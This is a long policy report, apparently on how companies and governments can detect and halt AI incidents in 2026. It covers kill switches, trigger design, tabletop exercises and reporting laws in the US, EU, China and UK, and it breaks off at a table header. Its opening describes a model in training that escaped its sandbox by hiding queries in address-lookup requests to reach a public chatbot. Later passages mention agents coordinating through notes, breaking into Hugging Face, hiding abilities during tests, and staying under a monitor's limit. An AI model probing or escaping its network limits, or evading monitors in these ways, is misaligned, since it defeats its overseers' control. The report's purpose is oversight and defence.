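An automatic halt at OpenAI failed on 20 September 2026. A model in training had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. When its search tools found nothing useful, it began testing the limits of its network access. The system that turns website names into numerical addresses should have blocked outside traffic but didn't. The model hid questions inside its address requests and got a public chatbot to answer them. It sent a test question about the capital of France, then 18 more questions.

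According to Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026), the first outside reply arrived at 9:50. OpenAI's monitor raised its highest alert 12 minutes later, and a reviewer saw it at 10:05. The software should then have stopped the run automatically, but it didn't, which left staff confused about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand at 12:34, more than two and a half hours after the alert, although nobody had to call a committee or contact another organisation.

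The delay did little harm this time, but a rule for what to do when the halt fails would probably have shortened it. For example, OpenAI could have told reviewers to stop any run still going five minutes after a top-level alert and investigate afterwards. Without such a rule, people may assume a run is still going because someone has decided it is safe.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI announced in November. Every research job gets an identifier, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room that the job may continue. After an order to stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the software denies all requests, so the models stop. OpenAI put the check in a layer that all research jobs share because researchers change their own code too often for it to hold critical protections.

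The 35 seconds start when the order arrives, so Control Room would not shorten an argument about whether to give the order. A monitoring model can give it without a person, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, but the model first has to detect that the event is serious. After the September incident, OpenAI found other agents that had reached outside services by the same route, and its monitor had not assigned the expected severity to all of them. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* adds that OpenAI had sometimes treated an agent's failure to find what it was looking for as a sign that it had not got out.

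Stopping a model does not undo its earlier actions. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* points out that halting an agent may not cancel a payment if the agent has already sent the instruction to another system. It cites guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may also need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models. A plan for halting a system should therefore list the connections to cut and the actions to check or reverse.

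### When software should decide, and when a person should

The choice depends mainly on the cost of a false halt and the damage that occurs while a person is deciding. Suppose a real escape causes $500,000 of damage an hour and a person takes two and a half hours to stop it, so waiting costs $1.25 million. A false halt of a research run wastes $20,000 of computer time. Halting automatically is better when

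p × $1,250,000 > (1 − p) × $20,000

which is true if the alert has more than about a 1.6% chance of being real. If a person could decide correctly in five minutes, waiting would cost only about $42,000 and the break-even probability would rise to 32%. For a product that millions of people use, a false halt might cost $5 million, and the break-even probability would be 80% even if the person took two and a half hours. Developers therefore have a strong case for automatic halts on internal tests, where most of the incidents of 2026 began, and a weaker one for halting popular products without human judgement.

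US senator John Kennedy has compared his proposed AI off switch to the cord on a jet ski, which cuts the engine if the driver falls off, according to Infobae. The comparison suits a research run better than a system a hospital relies on. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* notes that a shutdown could disrupt critical services, and that it is unclear whether the vendor or the customer should have the right to order one. A law requiring developers to build a switch may leave that question open.

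For widely used products, a duty officer can act faster than a committee and with more judgement than software. The officer needs a short written list of powers, such as pausing one feature, cutting an agent's network access or ordering staff to preserve logs. Anything more drastic would go to the committee.

Having staff on call did not stop OpenAI's test before the Hugging Face intrusion, but a rule to stop by default might have. The rule could require the officer on call to halt a test unless a second person, working from different records, agreed that the alert had a harmless explanation. Employers would also have to accept some needless halts, because an officer who expects blame for every false alarm will wait for more evidence.

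Temporary orders make it easier to act on weak evidence because they limit the harm a mistake can do. In US federal courts, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. An AI regulator could similarly suspend a feature for 72 hours based on one credible report. The regulator would then have to justify any extension, and the developer would not have to prove its system safe to restore the feature.

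Choosing how long an order should last is difficult. OpenAI and the Australian government took weeks to work out what an agent had done in the Medicare portal, so a 72-hour order could easily lapse before anyone understood the incident. Regulators should be able to extend an order, but someone other than the official who issued it should decide, after asking what investigators have learned since it was issued.

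### Famine warnings and flood money

The 2011 famine in Somalia shows that a warning may achieve little if it obliges nobody to act. From August 2010, the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network and a UN food-security unit warned repeatedly about drought in Somalia. In March 2011 they reported that famine was possible in some areas if the spring rains failed. The rains failed, and on 20 July the UN declared a famine in parts of the south. Most of the aid money arrived after that. About 258,000 people died because of the crisis between October 2010 and April 2012, many of them before the declaration.

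In effect, donors were using the famine declaration as their trigger, although it requires evidence of mass death. To declare a famine, analysts normally need to find that at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, more than 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, and more than two people in every 10,000 are dying each day. Those thresholds are reasonable for classifying a disaster, but donors who wait for them will pay for food far too late.

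Earlier money would not have removed every obstacle to aid. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of southern Somalia and obstructed aid agencies, and some agencies feared prosecution under US counterterrorism law if their aid reached the group. A trigger may therefore have to activate legal permissions as well as release money. For AI incidents, the most useful permission might let a developer share logs with its competitors for a few days without breaking antitrust or confidentiality rules.

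To avoid delays, the UN's emergency fund agreed with aid agencies before Bangladesh's 2020 floods on which forecasts would release money, how much, and what the agencies would spend it on. A forecast about ten days ahead would start preparations, and a more reliable one about five days ahead would start the main response. River forecasts met both conditions in July. The World Food Programme then sent about $53 by mobile phone to each of 23,434 households along the Jamuna river before the flood peaked.

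The economist Ashley Pople and her colleagues later surveyed households that had received the money and similar flood-affected households that had not. Recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were eating better, had lost fewer assets and had taken on less costly debt.

This is good evidence that the payments helped, but weaker evidence that paying early mattered. The programme did not choose recipients by lottery, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the result. The main comparison was also between receiving cash and receiving none. A study of early payment would compare families paid before the peak with families paid the same amount weeks after it.

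The pilot's designers also chose an action that would have been useful even after a false alarm. If the river had not risen, poor families would still have received about $1.2 million, which they could have spent on food or debts. An AI body can look for similar steps, such as asking companies to preserve their logs and replace exposed passwords. Little is lost if the suspected intrusion turns out to be a software bug.

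### How a trigger can backfire

Stock exchanges have used automatic halts for decades. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020 as Covid-19 spread, and trading resumed each time. On 16 March the index fell further after the halt and closed down 12%, but no rush of selling pushed it past the 13% limit. A working group of exchanges and other financial firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market, although the exchanges were partly judging their own rules.

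China introduced a similar system in January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed for the day after a 7% fall. Prices hit both limits on the first trading day of the year. Three days later they hit both again within half an hour of the opening, and the authorities suspended the system that evening.

As the index neared a 5% fall, investors feared that they would soon be unable to sell, so they sold faster and brought on the halt. When trading resumed, a further fall of two percentage points would end trading for the day, so they rushed to sell again. China's securities regulator blamed this "magnet effect". How much of the fall the rule caused is unclear, because investors were also worried about a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

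The American limits were further apart, and a 7% fall was very rare there. Chinese share prices were more volatile, so a 5% fall was much closer to an ordinary bad day. This suggests setting the first limit where normal activity seldom reaches it, and leaving a wide gap between a mild first step and a drastic one. But a trigger set too high leads to action too late, as happened with the famine thresholds.

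AI developers and users could produce a magnet effect too. If a government announces that it will restrict an open-weight model after ten confirmed cases of serious misuse, people will download copies while they still can as the count approaches ten. A developer that must pause at a certain test score might release its model early or stop testing just below that score. An agent that learns a monitor's limit may also stay under it.

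A body can reduce these incentives by choosing a first step that people have little reason to avoid, such as a confidential call or an order to keep records. It should also be free to act below a threshold if it sees people rushing to act before the threshold is reached. River forecasts do not have this problem because the families in Bangladesh could not affect the level of the Jamuna.

### Emergency powers and agreements on the shelf

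*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, proposes arrangements that governments could make in advance. It argues that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding agreements on AI close to impossible for now. It also argues that rapid progress may come only when a crisis makes inaction too harmful, so governments should prepare for that moment. Much of the paper therefore focuses on using a crisis to make progress rather than on preventing one, but some of its tools could work earlier.

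One proposal is for governments to draft treaties before a crisis. They would settle the scope, main obligations and technical language, and divide the text into modules so that they could use the parts that suited a particular crisis. They would rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible. Chatham House cites as an example the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits gases used in refrigeration and air conditioning. An American-led draft was ready years before governments agreed to the amendment.

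The example also shows that a finished draft saves the time needed to write the text, but not the time needed to persuade governments or ratify it. Governments adopted the amendment in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019. Chatham House suggests postponing difficult questions about enforcement, sovereignty and who pays, which makes a draft easier to produce but means governments would have to settle the hardest questions during the crisis. In an incident lasting hours, a treaty could help only if governments had already ratified it and agreed that a defined event would bring its emergency provisions into force.

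Protocols inside existing organisations look more practical. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to AI failures in markets without a new treaty.

Chatham House also wants governments to create emergency powers that activate automatically when predefined conditions are met. These would include powers to demand data quickly, temporarily restrict an AI system and open international crisis channels. Automatic activation helps when ministers have a reason to hesitate. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which criminals were using a model made by a company the state had publicly funded. Acting against the company meant admitting a failure and harming a strategic asset.

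Governments could also misuse these powers. They might stretch the definition of an emergency, demand records of critics' conversations with a chatbot, or restrict a service that gives unwelcome answers before an election. Chatham House proposes judicial limits, public scrutiny and strict transparency as safeguards, but does not specify how quickly a court would have to act.

British pandemic law shows why review must be fast. In urgent cases ministers could impose public health rules at once, and the rules lapsed after 28 days unless Parliament approved them. In 2020 ministers changed the rules so often that MPs sometimes debated versions that had already been replaced. AI restrictions may last only days, so a 28-day review would usually come after they had ended. A judge with independent technical advice should check within a day or two whether the facts met the condition for imposing them.

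Each power could also have its own threshold, since evidence that justifies requesting logs may be far too weak to justify a shutdown. Publishing the thresholds would let courts and the public check how a government used its powers. It would also show developers how to stay just below them, but secret thresholds would be worse because nobody outside government could tell a real emergency from a pretext.

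### What rehearsals have found

Participants at the London meeting concluded that many AI organisations have response plans that exist mainly on paper. Airlines and nuclear operators have to practise for emergencies regularly, but The Future Society reports that AI staff may be untrained or have forgotten their training, and that organisations may not know which other teams they would depend on or whether their communication channels would work under pressure. It recommends that developers and major users show they can respond to an incident before they deploy a high-risk system.

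Most of the published results come from tabletop exercises run by RAND, a US research institute. In the European exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. Without agreed triggers, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding, and they found international negotiations too slow to help.

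The scenario then introduced a competing open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards. Officials lost the leverage they had over FlowGPT's developer, because they could not stop other people from running copies of the new model. A plan that relied only on shutting systems down would have failed at that point. Shamir and colleagues report that the officials also wanted advance reviews of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could decide what to protect first.

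Uncertainty about the culprit caused similar trouble in four American exercises described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Players advised the US president during a huge cyberattack that turned out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI agent. They also thought the government had no plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems, and lacked the means to carry one out.

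Faster attribution would help, but it may be hard to achieve. In seven games about foreign influence campaigns, players also struggled to identify who was responsible and choose a response in time, according to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*. A pre-agreed plan should therefore begin with steps that make sense whoever is responsible, such as isolating affected systems, saving evidence and switching to backup communications, and leave retaliation until officials have identified the attacker.

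*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on another series of exercises, ten in all, about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The 119 participants named better biological surveillance and early warning as the most urgent need.

These exercises help find gaps, but they are weaker evidence that a particular remedy works. The players knew from the start that they were in a crisis, which removes much of the difficulty of early warning. Their wish for agreed thresholds is an informed opinion about what would have helped. A stronger test would give half the groups a trigger and a list of permitted actions, give the other half neither, and measure how long each group took to act and how often it overreacted to a false alarm.

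Other rehearsals have left less for outsiders to learn from. The US government held its first AI incident exercise with industry in June 2024, when more than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated attack, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. The organisers meant it to feed into a shared playbook. AI companies have also been rehearsing catastrophes in private, so other companies can't learn from the results. OpenAI has confirmed that it holds such exercises, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*.

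Technical drills can give clearer answers than discussions. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and checks that they have lost access to every system and are doing nothing more. The drill should include agents that work as a team, because stopping one may leave others running. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. A drill like this might have exposed the fault in OpenAI's automatic halt before September.

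Drills need some safeguards to keep them from being mistaken for real events. In November 1979, a simulated missile attack appeared on live American displays. Checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, but air-defence aircraft had already taken off. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* warns that AI tools could repeat this mistake if one tool summarises an exercise report without its label and another treats the summary as fact. It recommends labels that stay attached to every exercise message, and login credentials that expire when the exercise ends.

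## What can today's national and European bodies do before harm occurs?

Officials in the European Union and China can order a company to act on a suspected risk before anyone gets hurt, while officials in the United States and Britain can look into the risk but mostly depend on the company's cooperation. In all four, most reporting duties begin only after something has gone wrong, so even a body with strong preventive powers may learn of a danger too late to use them.

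### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the US government's main body for AI incidents, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. (His administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general.) The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October, as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026).

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. His vice chairs are Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary in charge of technology; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition regulator. Infostart's *Donald Trump megint lépett egy váratlan MI-ügyben* (2026) also lists the vice president and the defence and treasury secretaries as members. The Force reports directly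 to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

A group this senior can get the president's attention quickly, but it is poorly suited to screening weak signals. In the Cold War missile-warning system, people of this rank joined a conference only after duty officers had assessed the alert. Michael leads a committee on reporting and response that could do this screening. The other two committees deal with critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

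It's unclear how long the Force will exist. CNA reported that the White House had established it for 120 days, which would end on 12 February 2027 if the count began with the charter. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes the 120 days as a deadline for sending recommendations to the president, so the group might continue afterwards. If it doesn't, another agency will have to run any reporting system it has designed.

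The Force has already responded quickly to an incident that hurt nobody. Anthropic told the State Department about its model's visa applications on 8 October. By the next day, six days before their first formal meeting, the Force's leaders had demanded that AI companies disclose incidents immediately and repair any damage. But the applications had stopped long before, so responding quickly did not change the outcome.

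The demand named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. It also did nothing to speed up detection, and slow detection accounted for most of the delay in the Philadelphia case.

### Does the federal reporting system exist yet?

At its October meeting, Trump's AI task force gave Michael the job of developing ways for AI companies to send "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. "Early warnings" suggests that companies could report a risk before it became an incident. The system was still under development in November, at the stage of setting standards rather than ready for companies to use. On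 12 November Michael spoke about progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

The Force met six companies on 3 December to set dates for the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments they signed in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the results. By 31 December each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it will have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have a board committee review its compliance. None of these commitments covers reporting incidents. The outside auditors might still find incidents that staff missed by reading old logs, but the companies have not set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

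No federal law requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and the Force is not a regulator, as Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out. Clayton has said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. Either agency would need to identify an existing law that the company had broken, which is easier after an intrusion than after a worrying test result. In October, Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory reporting.

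The history of a related rule suggests this could take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. It was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). A Senate bill would impose a 72-hour deadline on large AI suppliers to the Pentagon, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, but the bill would cover only part of the industry.

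Secrecy has made the federal plans harder to judge. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that the White House did not plan to publish its earlier framework for advanced models, and that the companies it had consulted were largely relying on memory for its contents. The article also reports that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by models they hadn't released.

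### The ten federal practices

The day after the Force's first meeting, three agencies published more detailed advice. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. (The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency.)

| Stage | Practices | Example |
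|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff readiness | Limit each agent's network access to an approved list |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Checks on the monitors | Plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has left its test environment |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Pause similar agents as well as the one that misbehaved |
| Recover | 7. Containment checks before a restart | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
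| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Tell organisations whose systems the agent used on its way to another target |

The definitions make the practices useful for early warning. The full definition of a control incident covers an operator's implicit limits as well as its written ones. It applies whether or not the agent affects anyone outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

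A control near miss comes earlier than an ordinary near miss, because what almost happens is the breaking of a limit, which might itself have been harmless. The notes that OpenAI's agents left each other in May would probably have counted as either a control incident or a control near miss. A developer could argue that exchanging notes was not "significant" enough to be a control incident, but it would be much harder to argue that agents with unauthorised internet access, coordinating during a hacking test, presented no foreseeable risk of one.

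The definition excludes actions caused by an attacker, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The agencies treat such actions as instructed, even though the agent's operator never asked for them. This exclusion makes sense for research into why agents break rules on their own, but responders often won't know the cause in the first hours. A company should therefore report first and classify the event later. Michael's planned system would also cover hacks and jailbreaks, so together the two schemes could cover both the actions attackers cause and those agents take on their own.

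Under practice 9, a developer first meets any legal duty to report, including to CISA and law enforcement. According to National Law Review, it then voluntarily shares details of control incidents and near misses with NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests advanced models, and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which systems it compromised. National Law Review mentions no deadline for the reports and no duty on either office to call a meeting when it receives one.

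The practices would have mattered most on 7 July, when OpenAI restarted its tests, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The agencies advise a developer to resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, and to verify first that its shutdown mechanisms, logging and network restrictions work. If OpenAI had checked whether the repaired controls would have stopped the agents' earlier behaviour, it might have found the remaining weakness, and its leaders would have had a reason to ask what that behaviour was.

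The agencies also ask developers to score the severity of incidents, but list severity scores as an area for future work. Until there is a shared scale, one company may treat an event as minor when another would report it the same day. MeriTalk reported that NIST plans workshops, exercises and a community of practitioners to work on such gaps.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga complains that the practices neglect the organisations that agents break into. Four developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, and the executive's tally, which includes other documented cases, is probably over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. None of those parties was training an agent, so the document was not mainly written for them. The complaint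 is partly unfair, because under practice 8, developers should notify victims and share timelines and transcripts with them. But a victim that detects the intrusion first, as Hugging Face did, gets little advice on what to do before it knows whose agent is responsible. The agencies do ask developers to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents, which would help once the victim has a suspect.

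Although the practices are voluntary, National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably. That could lead developers to adopt them for fear of lawsuits, but it would not give anyone in government the power to intervene while an incident was developing.

### California, New York and Illinois

State laws set firm deadlines for reporting incidents but give the bodies that receive the reports little power to prevent harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports to the state within 72 hours. The state is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time as New York's law. Its most distinctive requirement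 is a yearly independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028.

New York's three-day deadline will matter outside the state, because a company that operates nationally has to meet the shortest deadline that applies to it. Three days is still a long time for an incident involving software agents, and the period begins only once the developer has determined that a reportable incident has occurred.

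In November, a panel of experts appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that California shorten its 15-day deadline to 48 hours and require companies to report a wider range of incidents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

The wider range of incidents matters more than the shorter deadline. In a case like the Australian one, a 48-hour limit would have produced a report four weeks earlier, but only if the law had covered the incident. Under SB 53's narrow definition, OpenAI probably would not have had to report it at all.

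The panel also proposes letting state officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. No US state body described here can do that now. But if officials must wait for a refusal, a company could use up the available time by promising to look into the problem. A short deadline for the company's answer would fix this. The panel would also require developers to show in advance that they can shut their models down, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). That might do more good than the power to order a shutdown, since an order is useless if the developer can't carry it out.

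Another recommendation would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. They may see an early sign that managers have decided not to report, and a state office has few other ways to find out. All of this needs legislation, and California legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December.

### The European Union's qualified alert

The EU has the clearest legal procedure for acting on suspicion. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a scientific panel of experts may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" before anyone has been harmed, if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses "a concrete identifiable risk at Union level". It can also send one if it suspects that a model is capable enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk, which means large-scale harm that could spread across the EU. The panel can have up to 60 members,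 who must be independent of AI developers. In each alert, it must give its reasons, describe the facts and name a contact point at the developer.

The European Commission, which runs the AI Office, may then use a series of powers after informing a board of national representatives:

- It can require the developer to hand over documents and information.
- It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
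- It can request that the developer reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Under the Act, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can start an evaluation without waiting for an alert. A developer that refuses the request may have to pay up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

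This is a preventive mandate backed by real powers, and none of the US bodies has anything similar. Its main weakness is that every step is optional. The panel "may" send an alert and the Commission "may" respond, and the Act sets no deadline for either. Article 99 of the UN Charter is discretionary in the same way, and secretaries-general have seldom used it. The Commission could reduce this problem by promising to tell the panel what it had decided and why within, say, three working days of an alert.

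The panel also has no direct access to developers' logs. It can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but it first needs some reason to ask. The experts can therefore more easily warn about a public model, which they and other researchers can test, than about an agent misbehaving inside a company's network. For example, they could warn that a new open-weight model gives novices too much help with pathogens, but the Commission could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

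Article 90 has applied only since 2 August 2026, too late for the panel to use it to send an alert about the signs that preceded the Hugging Face intrusion. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish alerts, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the panel has ever sent one. Publishing an alert could harm a developer if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, but the Commission could at least publish how many alerts it receives each year and how long it takes to answer them.

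### European deadlines and the postponed rules

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets the same reporting deadlines as Article 73, which covers high-risk systems. They range from 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and the code also sets a five-day deadline for serious security breaches. Developers of general-purpose models report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, while Article 73 reports go to national market surveillance authorities. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duty to report serious incidents without undue delay is binding.

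Article 73 will cover few incidents for now because the EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, delays the rules for high-risk systems. They move from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Providers have no duty to report on high-risk systems until the rules that define those systems apply. The duties on general-purpose models keep their original dates.

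A less obvious gap is that the Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, although the code asks developers to manage risks throughout a model's life. Most of the incidents in the summer of 2026 involved models in training or testing, so a developer could argue that it did not have to report them to the Commission. OpenAI did send the Commission a report about its agents' takeover of a German wiki, but future reporting shouldn't depend on a company choosing to interpret its duties broadly.

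### China

China's deadlines are much shorter on paper. Under rules that took effect in November 2025, an operator of critical information infrastructure must report a sufficiently serious cybersecurity incident to its supervising department and the police within one hour. If the incident is in one of the top two severity classes, the department has another half-hour to report it to the national authorities. Most other network operators must report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, within four hours, compared with California's standard limit of 15 days.

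These rules cover an AI incident only if it is also a cybersecurity incident, which they define by the damage it does. They would cover an agent that disabled a hospital's computers, but not a model that hid its abilities during a test. China's 2023 measures on generative AI add a duty to stop and report illegal content, but they apply to services offered to the public and exempt a company's internal research. The deadlines are short, but they start only after something has gone wrong, and the rules leave out much of the internal testing that caused trouble in the United States.

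China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, names AI security as a risk that officials should monitor, which gives them a reason to prepare before an incident. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) examines how the country's existing AI regulations could support emergency preparedness and suggests extending them. It reviews four regulatory instruments and companies' voluntary initiatives, so an emergency planner has to assemble a procedure from several documents.

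Responsibility is also divided. The CAC shares oversight with the industry and science ministries, the economic planning agency and others, according to Delo, and China has no central body for AI safety. Some of these agencies lack technical staff, and many of the best experts work at research institutes that can't compel a company to show them its most advanced models or its internal logs. Western governments have the same split between expertise and authority.

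China's earliest intervention has been less formal. Delo reports that the government has sent officials from the CAC and the planning agency to AI companies to discuss possibly limiting the release of the most advanced models. Such a visit needs no incident, threshold or vote. Companies have strong reasons to listen because the state has so much power over them in other ways. But outsiders can't check what evidence prompted the visit, and companies may say less in later conversations if they expect honesty to lead to restrictions.

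### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute has technical knowledge but no power to give orders. It is part of the government's technology department and tests advanced models, mostly through voluntary arrangements with developers. It can therefore learn of a dangerous ability before a model is released. Its annual budget is nearly $90 million, compared with $15 million for its American counterpart, CAISI, according to Delo. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, so the institute relies mostly on the goodwill of foreign companies.

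If the institute found something alarming, it would have to persuade ministers or another agency to act. Ministers can call a meeting of the government's emergency committee, known as COBR, without waiting for harm. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 also lets them make regulations when a serious emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur" and existing laws may not be enough. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, or after seven if Parliament doesn't approve them.

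That wording allows action before harm occurs, but the threshold is very high. It could cover an agent that was about to disable the power grid, but not a test result suggesting that next year's model might do so. Britain has little between a researcher's private warning and these emergency powers. Shaffer Shane's proposed reporting system would fill part of the gap by giving one office a continuous view of incidents and near misses, so it could tell ministers when a pattern justified a meeting. Britain could more easily enforce a duty to report on companies that do business there than an order to shut down computers in another country.

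### Should a near miss be safe to report?

GovAI, an AI governance think tank, has made the most direct proposal for getting early signs to these bodies. In 2026 it recommended that reporting regimes cover near misses and that governments find ways to encourage candid, early reporting, as Hoefer explains. Over time, the bodies could also use these reports to learn which alarming test results rarely lead to harm, and so avoid unnecessary meetings.

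The objection is that prosecutors and plaintiffs can use a candid report against the company that files it. The Super Intelligence Force's structure adds to this worry. Michael's committee is supposed to receive early warnings, while Ferguson, another of the Force's leaders, heads both the law enforcement committee and a regulator that can take companies to court. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the Justice Department has also set up its own AI task force to organise its criminal and civil cases and act as its main point of contact with the Force. Given this arrangement, a company's lawyer would probably advise saying as little as possible.

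Suppose that reporting a near miss exposes a company to $2 million in expected legal costs. If it stays silent, it has a 5% chance of being found out and losing $20 million in fines and business. Silence therefore costs $1 million on average, half as much as reporting. The government could raise fines until being found out costs $40 million, which would only make the two options equal, or it could protect the company so that reporting costs less than $1 million.

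When an AI agent breaks into someone else's system, the victim may well notice. If the chance of discovery is 50%, staying silent costs the company $10 million on average, so it already has a good reason to report. Legal protection is therefore most useful for near misses that nobody outside the company could detect. Penalties work better for incidents with an outside victim, who also has a stronger claim to compensation.

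American aviation has used this approach for decades. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator, a separate body, generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. CAISSI could play NASA's role for AI more easily than the Force could, because CAISSI is not an enforcement agency. Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI, because so few companies train the most advanced models that a description of the incident might identify the developer.

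The main risk of protecting reports is that a company could report a serious failure quickly to escape responsibility for it. Lawmakers can limit this risk by protecting the report but not the underlying facts. The 2022 US law on critical infrastructure takes roughly this approach. It keeps the report out of court, but plaintiffs can still try to prove the same facts from other evidence, such as the company's own logs. A company that left something important out of its report should lose the protection.

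The Force has moved towards leniency, although accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reported that officials had urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious security incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences were overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks. CNA also reported that the aim was to encourage critical infrastructure providers to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The last two accounts suggest that the relief is for victims of attacks. If so, it would help Hugging Face more than OpenAI, and AI developers, who usually see the first signs, would have as much reason as before not to report them.

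### Which body can act earliest?

The table is ordered roughly from the earliest possible action to the latest. It covers formal powers and China's informal visits, but not whether officials would use them in time.

| Body | Earliest point at which it can act | What reaches it, and when | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
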